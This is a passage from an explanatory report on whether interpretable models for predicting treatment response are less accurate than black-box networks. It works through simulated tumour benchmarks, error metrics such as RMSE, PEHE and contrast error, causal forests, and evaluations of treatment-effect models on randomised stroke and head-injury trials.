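Tests on simulated patients do not show that interpretable models are consistently less accurate. When researchers re-tested thirteen published models on simulated tumours in 2026, the best network predicted tumour size more accurately than INSITE, the equation-finding method from the third section. But for the largest tumours, INSITE was better at predicting how much the outcomes of two treatment plans would differ, which is what a doctor choosing between them needs to know. In tests of a single treatment decision, a black box was usually more accurate than models that people can partly read. All these results depend heavily on who wrote the simulation and how they measured error.

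### What the scores measure

Researchers can't settle this question with real patient records, because the records don't show how each patient would have responded to other treatments. In a simulator, they can run the same tumour under ten treatment plans, with the same growth rate, sensitivity to treatment and random disturbances each time. The resulting tumour sizes differ only because of the plan, and researchers can compare each size with a model's prediction.

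The usual score for such predictions is the counterfactual root mean squared error (RMSE):

RMSE = √( average of (predicted outcome − true outcome)² )

The average covers all patients and all the plans tried on them. As before, errors for simulated tumours are percentages of 1,150 cubic centimetres, so an error of 3% is about 35 cubic centimetres.

For a single decision to treat or not, researchers usually score the predicted treatment effect instead of the predicted outcome. Their score is called PEHE, for "precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects". Despite the name it measures error, so lower is better:

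PEHE = √( average of (predicted effect − true effect)² )

Suppose a drug adds 4 points to one patient's health score and nothing to another's. A model that predicts 2 points for both gets the average effect right, but its PEHE is 2.

Tests that use PEHE often take the characteristics of real people and simulate only their outcomes. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes two such data sets, of 16,177 and 2,675 people, based on an American job-training programme. The simulated outcomes depend only on recorded characteristics, so there is no unmeasured confounding. This makes methods easier to compare, but it leaves out the problem most likely to cause errors in a model trained on hospital records.

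### Advantages built into a simulator

If an ODE generates the simulated outcomes, a method that searches for ODEs has an advantage. On a simple drug model, where INSITE's library contained every term in the simulator's equation, its error was a twentieth of the best network's. Its lead was much smaller on simulated tumours, where the library lacked some of the terms. Even the tumour simulator suits an equation fairly well, because every tumour follows the same smooth law. For example, the simulator doesn't include resistant cells that take over halfway through treatment.

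Simulators can help networks too, because networks improve with more data. A program can produce 10,000 patients in minutes, whereas a hospital may have a few hundred patients with the same disease and treatments.

The choice of formula matters just as much for a single treatment decision. Curth and van der Schaar (2021) showed this in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* with IHDP, the field's standard benchmark, which combines the characteristics of 747 premature infants with simulated outcomes. They investigated why networks had beaten causal forests by a wide margin on this benchmark.

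In the benchmark, an infant's expected outcome without treatment is an exponential function of its characteristics, and the expected outcome with treatment is a linear function. Forests predict by averaging over similar infants, so they do badly where the exponential curve is steepest. The treatment effect is the difference between the two functions, which is also hard to estimate directly, as causal forests do.

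The researchers then added the untreated outcome to the treated one, which cancelled the exponential part and made the effect linear. With the same methods, the causal forest now had the lowest error throughout, and almost all the other rankings also reversed.

They also found that a few extreme cases dominate the benchmark's average score. The benchmark consists of 100 simulated versions, and the standard deviation of the treatment effect between infants ranges from 0.04 to 51.51 across versions. Forests did better than networks in the versions where effects varied little, but those versions barely affect the average error.

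### Thirteen models, and two that ignore treatment

Zmysłowski and colleagues asked whether a low error on the tumour simulator means that a model has learned what treatment does. They trained thirteen published models on 10,000 simulated patients, with treatment strongly dependent on tumour size (γ = 10), and tested predictions five days ahead. They repeated the experiment ten times with newly simulated patients.

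They added two controls that don't use the proposed treatment. One repeats the last recorded tumour size, and the other always predicts the average size in the training data. They also tested their Masked Growth Network from the first section, which predicts the factor by which a tumour will grow or shrink, rather than its new size. Its structure matches the simulator, so it has the same kind of advantage as an equation search. It is still a black box, because nobody can read how it calculates the factor.

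Each model was tested on two sets of treatment plans. A one-dose plan gives either chemotherapy or radiotherapy once, on one of the five days. In a random plan, each treatment is given or withheld each day by coin flip. The table shows errors for the new network, the two controls and six of the published models, as percentages of 1,150 cubic centimetres.

| Model | One-dose plans | Random plans |
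|---|---|---|
| Masked Growth Network | 3.19 | 2.51 |
| TARNet | 3.50 | 2.79 |
| INSITE | 5.00 | 3.08 |
| Last tumour size (control) | 5.13 | 12.71 |
| Causal Transformer | 7.15 | 3.27 |
| G-Net | 7.52 | 3.30 |
| CRN | 10.60 | 3.82 |
| Average tumour size (control) | 12.54 | 4.64 |
| RMSN | 20.11 | 25.42 |

With one-dose plans, predicting that the tumour would stay at its last size beat ten of the thirteen published models. INSITE was one of the three that did better, but only slightly.

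The control does well because a single dose changes a tumour's size much less than tumours differ from one another. For example, suppose one tumour would measure 100 cubic centimetres under one plan and 94 under another, and a second tumour would measure 10 or 9.4. The choice of plan accounts for only 0.24% of the variation among these four numbers, so a model with no information about treatment could still explain nearly all of it.

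Zmysłowski and colleagues calculated the same share for their tests and found that the plan accounted for 5.5% of the variation in outcomes with one-dose plans and 21.5% with random ones. Under random plans, patients get about five doses in five days, so their tumours shrink a lot and the last recorded size becomes a poor guide to the outcome. Kacprzyk and colleagues used one-dose plans in INSITE's original tests and didn't include a control that ignores treatment.

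With one-dose plans, the error of TARNet, the most accurate published model, was 1.5 percentage points (about 17 cubic centimetres) lower than INSITE's. With random plans the gap was 0.29 points (about 3 cubic centimetres), and each model's error varied by more than twice that between runs. If the gap comes from using a readable equation, the loss of accuracy ranges from substantial to barely detectable, depending on which plans the researcher tries.

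The answer also depends on which networks are compared. INSITE had a lower error than all four networks from 2018 to 2022 under both sets of plans, consistent with its lead at long horizons in the original tests. TARNet, which wasn't in those tests, was designed for a single treatment decision, so Zmysłowski and colleagues had to adapt it to longer plans. It makes no special correction for confounding, and the version with balancing added did slightly worse, much as Huang and colleagues found for other networks.

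INSITE compared less well with the neural networks when treatment depended less strongly on tumour size (γ = 4). With one-dose plans, its error of 1.65 matched the Causal Transformer's. With random plans, its error was 1.14, and three of the four older networks did slightly better.

### The right size and the wrong effect

RMSE mixes two kinds of error, and only one of them matters when a doctor compares plans. Suppose a tumour would measure 100 cubic centimetres under plan A and 94 under plan B. Here are three models' predictions:

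| Model | Plan A | Plan B | RMSE | Contrast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97 | 97 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 107 | 101 | 7 | 0 |
| Third | 96 | 98 | 4 | 4 |

The first model gets the average size right but predicts no difference between the plans. The second overestimates both sizes by 7 cubic centimetres, yet correctly predicts that plan B leaves the tumour 6 cubic centimetres smaller. The third wrongly predicts that the other plan leaves the tumour smaller. The second model has the highest RMSE of the three, but it's the only one that would help the doctor choose.

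Contrast error removes the average level before comparing. For each patient, the researcher subtracts the mean prediction across plans from every prediction, does the same with the true sizes, and takes the RMSE of what is left:

contrast error = √( average of [(predicted − mean predicted) − (true − mean true)]² )

For the first model, the predictions become 0 and 0 and the true sizes become 3 and −3, so the contrast error is 3. For one patient, the two kinds of error add up exactly:

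RMSE² = (error in the mean)² + (contrast error)²

The second model's error of 49 is entirely error in the mean, while the first model's error of 9 is entirely contrast error. With only two plans, contrast error is half the error in the predicted treatment effect, so it plays the same role for treatment plans as PEHE does for a single decision.

The contrast error of a model that predicts the same size under every plan is a natural baseline. Any model that has learned something useful about treatment should have a lower contrast error.

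### Small tumours

Most of the thirteen published models failed that test on small tumours. Zmysłowski and colleagues sorted the tumours into ten equal groups by size before the plan began. In each of the five smallest groups, twelve of the models had a higher contrast error than a model that ignores treatment. The thirteenth, RMSN, did slightly better than the model that ignores treatment in two of the five groups, but the difference could have been chance.

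The table gives contrast errors in cubic centimetres under random plans at γ = 10.

| Model | Six smallest tenths | Next three tenths | Largest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked Growth Network | 0.16 | 4.8 | 38 |
| Any model that ignores the plan | 0.34 | 10 | 75 |
| Causal Transformer | 1.3 | 7.3 | 61 |
| INSITE | 4.0 | 8.1 | 43 |
| TARNet | 4.9 | 6.9 | 50 |
| G-Net | 5.6 | 9.4 | 54 |

For small tumours, INSITE's contrast error was almost twelve times that of a model that ignores treatment. For the largest tenth of tumours, INSITE had the lowest contrast error of any published model. With one-dose plans, it again had the lowest error of the published models for the largest tumours at γ = 4, and tied for the lowest with the balanced version of TARNet at γ = 10.

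TARNet had the lower overall error in the first table, but INSITE, the readable model, better predicted the differences between plans for the largest tumours. Those differences matter for choosing a treatment. Because the largest tumours also produce most of the squared error, INSITE's higher overall error must come from predicting the general level of tumour size, which affects every plan alike.

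INSITE probably fails on small tumours because its library includes a constant, which adds or removes the same volume every day whatever the tumour's size. If the constant were −1 cubic centimetre a day during radiotherapy, it would remove 5 cubic centimetres in five days, even from a tumour that measures only 0.1. Anyone who tried a very small tumour in the equation would notice this, and could delete the constant and refit the rest. Zmysłowski and colleagues didn't test this repair, so it isn't clear how much it would help or whether it would make predictions for large tumours worse.

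Errors of only a few cubic centimetres still matter for tumours this small. Once treatment has shrunk a tumour to almost nothing, a doctor has to decide whether to continue, and a model that is wrong by many times the tumour's size can't help with that decision.

Overall error hides the problem because squaring gives large misses more weight. If a model is wrong by 2 cubic centimetres on nine tumours and by 50 on a tenth, the tenth accounts for 99% of the squared error. In the tests, the largest 10% of tumours accounted for between 84% and 94% of it, depending on the model, and 86% for INSITE. Average absolute error doesn't square the misses, so large ones have less influence. By that measure, INSITE drops from fourth to eighth of the thirteen published models under random plans.

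The Masked Growth Network did better than a model that ignores treatment in all ten size groups, in every run. Much of this came from predicting a growth factor instead of a size, which correctly makes the predicted treatment effect shrink with the tumour. When Zmysłowski and colleagues had the network predict a change in volume instead, its overall error under random plans rose only from 2.49 to 2.75, but its error in the treatment effect (contrast error) rose from 0.16 to 2.1 for the smallest 60% of tumours.

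Even this network got some of the effect wrong. The researchers calculated how its predictions would change with a very small dose, which none of the models had seen in training. For the largest tumours, it predicted that radiotherapy would shrink them at a rate of 350 cubic centimetres per full dose, nearly twice the simulator's 186. CRN's average response implied that radiation made those tumours grow, though the response varied widely between runs.

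### How far to trust the tumour results

This workshop paper tested the models on one simulator and no real patients, and Zmysłowski and colleagues say that none of them is ready to inform treatment. The paper's warning about scores is convincing because the arithmetic behind it holds for any model, but the ranking of individual models is less certain.

In the main tests, at γ = 10, the researchers ran the older networks with settings tuned at γ = 4. RMSN had the third-lowest error of the published models at γ = 4 with random plans, but by far the highest at γ = 10. Its developers had reported an error of 1.14% at γ = 10, so the method itself is probably not that bad. INSITE also kept its released settings throughout, so it may have lost some accuracy in the same way.

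The models didn't all receive the same information either. INSITE used each patient's whole history and a recorded patient type that shifts sensitivity to treatment, while TARNet received only the last 16 days and no patient type. The comparison also omits several newer networks. The researchers left out CausalLongPFN and an earlier version of IGC-Net because their released settings didn't fit the test. IGC-Net had beaten all four older networks in its developers' own experiments.

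### A single decision

For a single treatment decision, the strongest challenge to readable models comes from a network called CausalPFN. Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) trained it once, in advance, on simulated data sets, as Zare and colleagues later did with CausalLongPFN. It had the best average PEHE rank across 310 tasks drawn from the infant benchmark, the ACIC 2016 competition benchmark and the job-training data.

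Ihlo and Behr ran the same tests on a more readable method, which they call an interpretable causal forest. They report that in most settings CausalPFN is more accurate than any of the forests they compared. They accept the lower accuracy because CausalPFN offers no direct way to see which covariates drive a prediction.

Their forest differs from an ordinary causal forest in how each tree chooses its questions. An ordinary causal forest picks the question that makes the estimated effects in the two resulting groups differ most. The new forest also considers how much a question corrects for confounding, and uses whichever reason is stronger:

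difference score = (n₁n₂ / n²) × (τ₁ − τ₂)²

correction score = (τ − weighted average of τ₁ and τ₂)²

Here τ is the estimated effect before the split, τ₁ and τ₂ are the estimates in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, which add up to n. (These are the formulas for the first question in a tree.)

The six imaginary patients from the first section, for whom the treatment does nothing, show how this works. Splitting on the first feature changes the estimated effect from one third to zero in both groups, so the difference score is 0 and the correction score is (1/3)², or 0.11. Splitting on the second leaves an apparent effect of one half in four patients and zero in two, so the difference score is 0.06 and the correction score is 0. An ordinary causal forest therefore splits on the second feature and finds a benefit that doesn't exist, while the new one splits on the first and labels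 the split as a correction for confounding.

Ihlo and Behr compared four kinds of forest. The first two in the table make predictions directly from their trees. The other two, GRF and Forest DML, add a separate statistical correction for confounding, so nobody can read their predictions directly from the trees. The numbers are PEHE, in thousands of dollars of earnings for the job-training data. The two job-training columns use comparison groups from different American household surveys.

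| Forest | Infants | ACIC 2016 | Job training, CPS | Job training, PSID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable causal forest | 2.99 | 1.57 | 9.99 | 15.93 |
| Ordinary causal forest | 3.72 | 2.19 | 9.58 | 16.02 |
| GRF | 3.67 | 1.32 | 12.33 | 22.91 |
| Forest DML | 4.53 | 1.48 | 12.95 | 22.99 |

A forest that predicts directly from its trees had the lowest error in three of the four columns, so among forests there is little sign that the simpler structure reduces accuracy. The ranking changes for the average effect across everyone. On the infant data, Forest DML was off by 8% and the interpretable forest by 21%. On the job-training data, Forest DML was off by more than 100%, which is worse than predicting no effect, while the interpretable forest was off by 39% and 18%.

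The new interpretable forest's main advantage was finding the covariates that drive the effect. Ihlo and Behr simulated data from four kinds of formula with between 5 and 50 covariates, then checked whether each forest gave more importance to the covariates in the effect's formula than to the rest. They scored each forest by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen covariate from the formula above a randomly chosen one outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. The interpretable forest scored almost 1 in every test, and the other forests usually scored lower.

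Three of the four kinds of simulation included covariates that confounded the comparison without changing the effect. In one of these three, where the chance of treatment, the outcome and the effect all jumped at thresholds, the interpretable forest was better at identifying which covariates mattered, but GRF and Forest DML predicted the effects most accurately.

These simulations somewhat suited the interpretable forest, because three of the four formulas involved effects that jump at a threshold, which a decision tree's yes-or-no questions can capture. CausalPFN wasn't in this part of the study, so the results don't show that a forest identifies the right covariates better than a good post-hoc explanation of CausalPFN would.

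CausalPFN's advantage is also weaker evidence of a trade-off between readability and accuracy than it seems. Its developers trained it on simulated data sets with no unmeasured confounding, and the benchmarks share that property, whereas a forest is trained from scratch on each data set. Some of the gap may come from CausalPFN's earlier training, and a small tree that copied its estimates might keep much of the benefit, as distilled trees did in the fifth section. Forests aren't fully readable either, since nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once. They give readers a ranking of covariates and the reasons for individual splits.

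CausalPFN is also not always the most accurate black box. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) compares it with three methods built on TabPFN, a general-purpose prediction network. When the data included every confounder, all three had lower errors than CausalPFN in each of four settings. In the default setting, the best had an error of 0.143, compared with 0.208 for CausalPFN.

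### What a fairer test would contain

Tests on simulated patients can show that a model fails. If a model can't beat a control that ignores treatment, even with clean data on 10,000 simulated patients, there's little reason to trust it on messier records. But these tests can't measure how much accuracy interpretable models lose in general, because the results depend partly on the simulator. They don't refute Rudin's claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate, but they don't confirm it for treatment response either.

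The most useful change would be to compare models that differ only in whether a person can read them. INSITE and TARNet also differ in their inputs, training and tuning, so any of these could explain the gap between them. Caron and colleagues came closer to this comparison by restricting a network to separate curves and changing nothing else. The restriction made the network's error slightly lower in one case and slightly higher in another.

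A fair test also needs several simulators, including some whose rules no term in the equation library can express. Ideally, people whose methods are not being tested would write them. *Composable Causality* (Ferdous and Gani, 2026) offers a toolkit that would make such a test easier. It lets researchers change one property of the simulated data, such as the shape of the equations, the noise or the pattern of missing values, while keeping everything else the same. They could then plot the ranking of methods against each property to see where an equation stops being the better choice.

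The toolkit also saves the random disturbances from a patient's first run and reuses them under a different treatment, which gives that patient's exact treatment effect. Ferdous and Gani say no earlier time-series benchmark provided this, although the tumour tests by Zmysłowski and colleagues also reused each patient's future disturbances across treatments.

Their work also shows why crude controls are worth including. In a separate task, working out which variables influence which, they noticed that variables later in a causal chain varied more. A crude method that sorted variables by how much they varied scored 0.93 out of 1, close to the best method's 0.99. When the researchers rescaled every variable to vary equally, the best method's score fell to 0.82, because much of its apparent performance had come from an accident of how the data were generated.

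Ferdous and Gani haven't yet used the toolkit to compare readable models with black boxes. Their first tests of treatment effects covered TARNet and three other estimators, none of which is a readable equation. They assigned treatment by coin flip, so there was no confounding to correct. They describe results from simulated data as "diagnostic rather than confirmatory", which seems right.

The tests should also vary the number of patients, perhaps from 50 to 10,000, because equations tend to have their biggest advantage when data are scarce. Every model should get the same patient information and the same amount of tuning.

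Finally, researchers should score the treatment decisions that a model leads to as well as its predictions. In the example with plans A and B, a doctor who followed the third model would choose plan A and leave the patient with a tumour of 100 cubic centimetres instead of 94. The second model had the highest RMSE, but a doctor who followed it would choose the better plan, B.

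## How can the models be compared on real patients?

Researchers cannot calculate contrast error or PEHE for real patients, as they can for simulated ones, because each record contains the outcome of only one treatment. They can compare predictions with recorded outcomes, but a model that predicts outcomes well can still be wrong about the effect of treatment. Randomised trials allow better tests, because researchers can use them to estimate the average effect in any reasonably large group of patients. When researchers applied readable and flexible methods to the same stroke trials, most methods of both kinds did no better than assuming that treatment works equally well for everyone.

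### A better forecast can give worse advice

Suppose patients of a certain kind have an average health score of 70 with a drug and 68 without it. Two models make these predictions:

| | With the drug | Without it | Error in each outcome | Effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 70 | 68 | | +2 |
| Model A | 68.5 | 69.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Model B | 73 | 71 | 3 | +2 |

Model A's forecast is closer whichever treatment a patient received, so anyone comparing the models on patient records would choose it. Yet following its forecasts would mean withholding a drug that helps. Curth and van der Schaar (2023) give a general version of this example in *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets*. They also note that some estimators predict only the treatment's effect, so there is no predicted outcome to compare with the records. And if doctors chose the treatments, predictions for treated patients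 are tested mainly on the kinds of patients doctors tend to treat.

In real trials, differences in treatment effect between patients can be a tiny part of what determines outcomes. The International Stroke Trial randomly assigned 19,435 patients to receive aspirin or not. Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues (2023), in *Do machine learning methods lead to similar individualized treatment rules?*, calculated that differences in aspirin's effect supplied only 0.7% of the information for predicting outcomes. A model could therefore miss these differences entirely and still predict outcomes almost as accurately.

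### Comparing predicted and observed benefit

In a randomised trial, the treated and untreated patients in any group are alike on average, so the difference in their outcomes estimates the treatment effect for that group. Researchers use this to test a model's calibration for benefit. They predict each patient's treatment effect with a model fitted without these patients' outcomes, then group the patients by predicted effect. They then compare each group's average prediction with the difference in average outcome between its treated and untreated patients.

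This invented trial has 4,000 patients. Each quarter contains 500 who received the drug and 500 who did not. Benefit is the reduction in the death rate, in percentage points.

| Quarter, by predicted benefit | Deaths without drug | Deaths with drug | Observed benefit | Predicted benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 60 (12%) | 50 (10%) | 2 | −2 |
| Second | 75 (15%) | 60 (12%) | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 100 (20%) | 75 (15%) | 5 | 6 |
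| Highest | 130 (26%) | 100 (20%) | 6 | 10 |

The model correctly predicts the average benefit of 4 points and the order of the groups. But its predictions range over 12 points, while the observed benefits range over only 4. A straight line through the four groups has a slope of 0.35, compared with 1 for a well-calibrated model. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) interprets a slope below 1 as overfitting, which means the model has fitted chance patterns as well as real differences. The paper recommends estimating the slope with a regression model instead of from groups.

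*Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (2025) adds up the errors in order of predicted benefit, from smallest to largest. In the table, observed benefit exceeds the prediction by 4 points and then 1, then falls short by 1 and then 4, so the running total goes 4, 5, 4, 0. This rise and fall is typical of an overfitted model. So far the method covers only yes-or-no outcomes in randomised trials.

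The false prediction of harm in the lowest quarter is realistic. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021) simulated treatments that worked equally well for everyone. In small and even medium samples, models that allowed the effect to vary still predicted harm for some patients, despite penalties against overfitting.

Even 4,000 patients give only a rough estimate of the slope in the table, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. The trial therefore shows that the model exaggerates differences between patients, but not that it ranks patients better than chance.

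### Ranking patients by predicted benefit

A model that predicted a benefit of 4 points for everyone would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't help a doctor decide whom to treat first. Researchers also check whether the patients with the highest predicted benefit gain more than average. In the table, the top quarter gains 6 points and the top half 5.5, compared with an average of 4 across all patients. A score called the area under the targeting operator characteristic averages this advantage over every possible size of top group.

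Another common score is the c-for-benefit, which *Individualized treatment effect was predicted best by modeling baseline risk* (2022) defines using matched pairs. The researcher pairs each treated patient with an untreated one with a similar predicted benefit. The pair's observed benefit is 1 if only the untreated patient died, −1 if only the treated patient died, and 0 if their outcomes were the same. The score is the chance that, of two pairs with different observed benefits, the one with the greater observed benefit also has the greater predicted benefit. Random guessing gives a score of 0.5, and Bouvier and colleagues note that scores above 0.6 are rare.

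Ranking scores don't account for the size of the prediction. If a model added 10 points to every predicted benefit, its ranking would stay the same, but it would now recommend the drug to everyone.

It therefore helps to calculate how many patients would die if doctors followed the model. The model in the table ranks the groups correctly, but doctors who followed it would withhold the drug from the lowest quarter, and 14.75% of all patients would die, compared with 14.25% if doctors treated everyone.

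### Readable and flexible methods on the same trials

Bouvier and colleagues trained 22 methods on two thirds of the hospitals in the stroke trial and tested them on the rest. They did the same with CRASH-3, a trial of the drug tranexamic acid in 9,072 patients with head injuries. Some of the methods used logistic regression, which gives a readable formula, and others used random forests.

The methods' recommendations about whom to treat differed widely. Depending on the method, between 11% and 90% of the stroke patients would receive aspirin. In the head-injury trial, one method recommended the drug for everyone and another for nobody. Agreement between methods was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In the stroke trial, pairs of logistic-regression methods scored 0.77 or above. Methods from different families mostly showed almost no agreement.

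If everyone in the stroke trial received aspirin, an estimated 39.6% would be alive and independent after six months, compared with 38.0% if nobody did. Only five of the 22 methods did better than treating everyone in this trial, and three did in the head-injury trial. Four of these eight gains were less than half a percentage point, well within the margin of error.

The other four came from two closely related methods, A-learning and the modified covariate method, which both beat treating everyone by 2.3 points in the stroke trial and 4 points in the head-injury trial. These results look too good, because in the head-injury trial they imply that the drug prevented death in 24% of one half of the patients and caused it in 21% of the other half, although its overall effect was under 2 points. No other method produced similar results. Bouvier and colleagues note that the two methods mainly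 chose patients with moderate coma scores and reactive pupils, which fits the trial's own findings. Still, an error in the analysis seems more likely than effects this large.

*Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 methods on the same stroke trial and on a Chinese one with 21,106 patients. The table gives the c-for-benefit of six methods in the first trial.

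| Method | Patients used for training | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one per treatment group | 0.541 | 0.502 |
| Random forest, one per treatment group | 0.972 | 0.491 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| GANITE (neural network) | 0.519 | 0.512 |
| CVAE (neural network) | 0.522 | 0.491 |

The random forests ranked the patients they were trained on almost perfectly, but ranked new patients no better than chance. Chen and colleagues also report a calibration score for 16 of the methods, and on new patients 14 of them scored worse than assuming the same treatment effect for everyone. None of the 17 methods estimated treatment effects reliably when trained on one trial and tested on the other, although even simple ones predicted the outcomes themselves well.

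Aspirin's effect may have varied little between patients in the stroke trial, where Bouvier and colleagues detected no statistically significant variation. If so, a good method should have predicted nearly the same effect for everyone, but most of these methods predicted differences that did not exist. When Chen and colleagues simulated trials in which treatment effects did vary between patients, logistic regression recovered the differences, while causal forests did poorly. The simulated outcomes followed a logistic formula, so this result mainly shows how useful it is to have the right equation.

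*Evaluation of machine-learning models to measure individualized treatment effects* (Roblin, Cournède and Michiels, 2025) compared two neural networks and two kinds of forest with a penalised Cox regression, a readable formula for the risk of death over time. The flexible methods did better. On data from cancer trials, the networks had the best calibration for benefit, and one of the forests had the best c-for-benefit.

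However, the regression could represent only straight-line effects. In one simulation, each marker X acted through the expression (2X − 1)², a symmetrical U-shape. The best straight line through that shape is flat, so the regression could not detect the effect. A formula with squared terms would have been just as readable and a fairer comparison.

Agreement between methods isn't good evidence that they are right, especially if the methods are similar. *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) applied four methods to a trial that measured blood pressure after 12 months, and the methods' estimates for individual patients correlated with each other above 0.95. But all four methods build their predictions from the same kind of tree model, so they could make the same mistakes.

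### Choosing a model when nobody sees the right answer

A modeller usually has to pick one of several candidate models. Curth and van der Schaar sort the available scores into three types. The simplest is the error in predicting recorded outcomes, and a modeller using it would pick Model A in the example above.

A plug-in score uses a referee. The modeller fits another treatment-effect model to held-out data, treats its estimates as the truth and picks the candidate closest to them. This favours candidates that resemble the referee. Suppose a drug has no effect at low and medium levels of some marker and adds 6 points at high levels, and the referee is a straight line:

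| Marker level | True effect | Straight-line referee | Straight-line candidate | Tree candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Medium | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| High | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The tree is exactly right, but the straight line gets a perfect score because its errors match those of the referee model. A neural network used as the referee could similarly favour networks over equations. The result of comparing readable and flexible models can therefore depend on which model is used as the referee.

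The remaining type of score builds a stand-in for each patient's treatment effect. In a trial where a coin flip decides treatment, the stand-in can be twice the outcome for treated patients and minus twice the outcome for untreated ones. If treated patients average 70 and untreated ones 66, the stand-ins average (140 − 132)/2 = 4, the true effect. Each stand-in is extremely noisy, but the average doesn't depend on a referee model. With health records, the modeller also has to estimate each patient's chance of treatment. Curth and van der Schaar found that these scores were less biased than plug-in scores towards models similar to those used to compute the score, but no score was best in every setting they tried.

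Yu and Sun (2024), in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, use such stand-ins to rank models by their error in the treatment effect. If τ is the true effect and τ̂ the prediction, the squared error is:

average of (τ − τ̂)² = average of τ² + average of (τ̂² − 2τ̂τ)

The first average on the right is the same for every model, so it can't affect the ranking. The second average, called Q, contains τ only multiplied by the prediction, so the stand-in can replace τ. A lower Q is better, and a model that always predicts zero has a Q of 0. In the calibration table, the four quarters contribute 12, −8, −24 and −20, so the model's Q is their average, −10. Predicting 4 points for everyone gives a Q of −16, which is better than the model's.

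### Testing a model built on records

Researchers can check whether confounding has distorted a model built on health records by applying the model, unchanged, to a later randomised trial of the same treatment. They use characteristics recorded before treatment to predict the treatment's effect on each participant, then make a calibration table. If the predicted benefits are too high in every group, confounding is one possible cause. Other possible causes are that the trial enrolled healthier patients, used a different dose or followed people for less time.

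Yu and Sun created a version of this test that avoids those differences. They drew 43,200 biased samples from 12 large randomised data sets, so that treatment was no longer random, as in ordinary records. They trained 16 methods on each sample and tested them on randomised patients from the same source.

In 62% of cases, the estimated effects were further from the truth than a prediction of zero for everyone. Where a constant effect was a useful prediction, only 20% of the estimates were more accurate. One method based on boosted trees did worse than predicting zero in 6% of samples, compared with 44% for a neural network called Dragonnet and 76% for a causal forest. A ridge regression had the best average rank, but it apparently had no terms for interactions between treatment and patient characteristics, in which case it predicted the same effect for everyone.

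Yu and Sun chose the data sets for variety and say that each problem needs careful tuning, so experts working on one disease might get better results. Still, the methods are standard and available in widely used software, and many users will run them much as Yu and Sun did.

### ObsNODE in a second hospital

External validation often means something weaker than a test against a trial. ObsNODE, which Wendland and colleagues introduced in April 2026, is a good example. It is a neural ODE that summarises the patient in a hidden state. In an ordinary neural ODE, two different hidden states can produce identical measurements, and nobody can tell from the records which state the patient is in. ObsNODE's structure rules this out. With one measured quantity and a state of two numbers, it reads:

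dz₁/dt = z₂ + φ₁(z₁, a)

dz₂/dt = φ₂(z₁, z₂, a)

Here z₁ is the measured quantity, a is the treatment, and φ₁ and φ₂ are neural networks. Suppose z₁ is creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and it is rising by 5 units an hour. If φ₁ gives 2, then z₂ must be 3. Real measurements are noisy and infrequent, so another network estimates the state, and the resulting value of z₂ is only approximate.

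ObsNODE tolerates hidden confounding only if it is brief. An unrecorded factor can affect both a treatment decision and the measurements taken at that moment, as long as its influence doesn't carry over to the next moment.

Wendland and colleagues trained ObsNODE on American intensive-care patients with sepsis and then tested it on patients in Amsterdam. The model predicts an organ-failure score called SOFA and three blood markers for patients on different antibiotics. The table gives the errors for predictions three hours ahead, as fractions of each measurement's standard deviation among the patients tested.

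| Measurement | American patients | Amsterdam patients |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA score | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Creatinine | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Bilirubin | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| ALT (liver enzyme) | 0.27 | 0.34 |

A network that performs this well in another country has learned more than the patterns specific to one hospital. Wendland and colleagues suggest that errors for creatinine and bilirubin were lower in Amsterdam because these markers were measured more often there. The markers could also have varied more among the Amsterdam patients, which would make the same absolute error a smaller fraction of the variation. For ALT, the error six hours ahead was higher in Amsterdam, at 0.86 compared with 0.47 at the original hospital. Wendland and colleagues didn't run any rival models on the Amsterdam data.

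The test covers only the antibiotics that patients received, and Wendland and colleagues acknowledge that clinical data can't show whether the predicted effects are right. In their simulated tumours, where the true effects are known, ObsNODE forecast tumour volume more accurately than the other models one or two treatment cycles ahead. But it estimated the average effects of five treatment plans, compared with a baseline plan, at 0.16 to 0.18, when the true values were between −0.01 and 0.01. The same network without the special structure was further off, at −0.53.

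### What studies of antidepressants report

Few published studies test treatment effects. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) screened 5,370 records and found 19 studies that predicted outcomes for two or more drug treatments.

| What the study did | Studies, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Trained a separate model for each drug | 9 |
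| Grouped patients by symptoms or course of illness | 9 |
| Used one model to compare drugs for each patient | 1 |
| Tested a model on outside data | 7 |
| Reported calibration | 1 |
| Used a formal explanation method | 2 |

According to the review's abstract, no study used a formal explanation method, but its text describes two that did. The one study that reported calibration did so for the chance of recovery on each drug, not for treatment benefit.

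Linear and logistic regression were common, and deep learning was less so. Several studies used readable models, but often because they helped select useful variables rather than because anyone planned to read them. According to He and colleagues, accuracy depended more on the data than on the algorithm.

The best results came from small studies that didn't test their models on outside patients. One network that used brain-wave recordings from 224 patients reached accuracies of 87% to 95%. The largest study, with 77,226 patients, tested its models at another site, where they scored between 0.63 and 0.66 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Another study's models averaged 70% accuracy across its drugs, but the only model it tested on outside patients reached 61%.

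A model's advantage over doctors can also disappear on outside data. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* (Fülöp, Tóth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 studies of warfarin dosing, half of which included an external test. In one study, a random forest's predicted doses were off by 1.0 milligram a day, compared with 1.3 for physicians. On outside data, both were off by 1.8.

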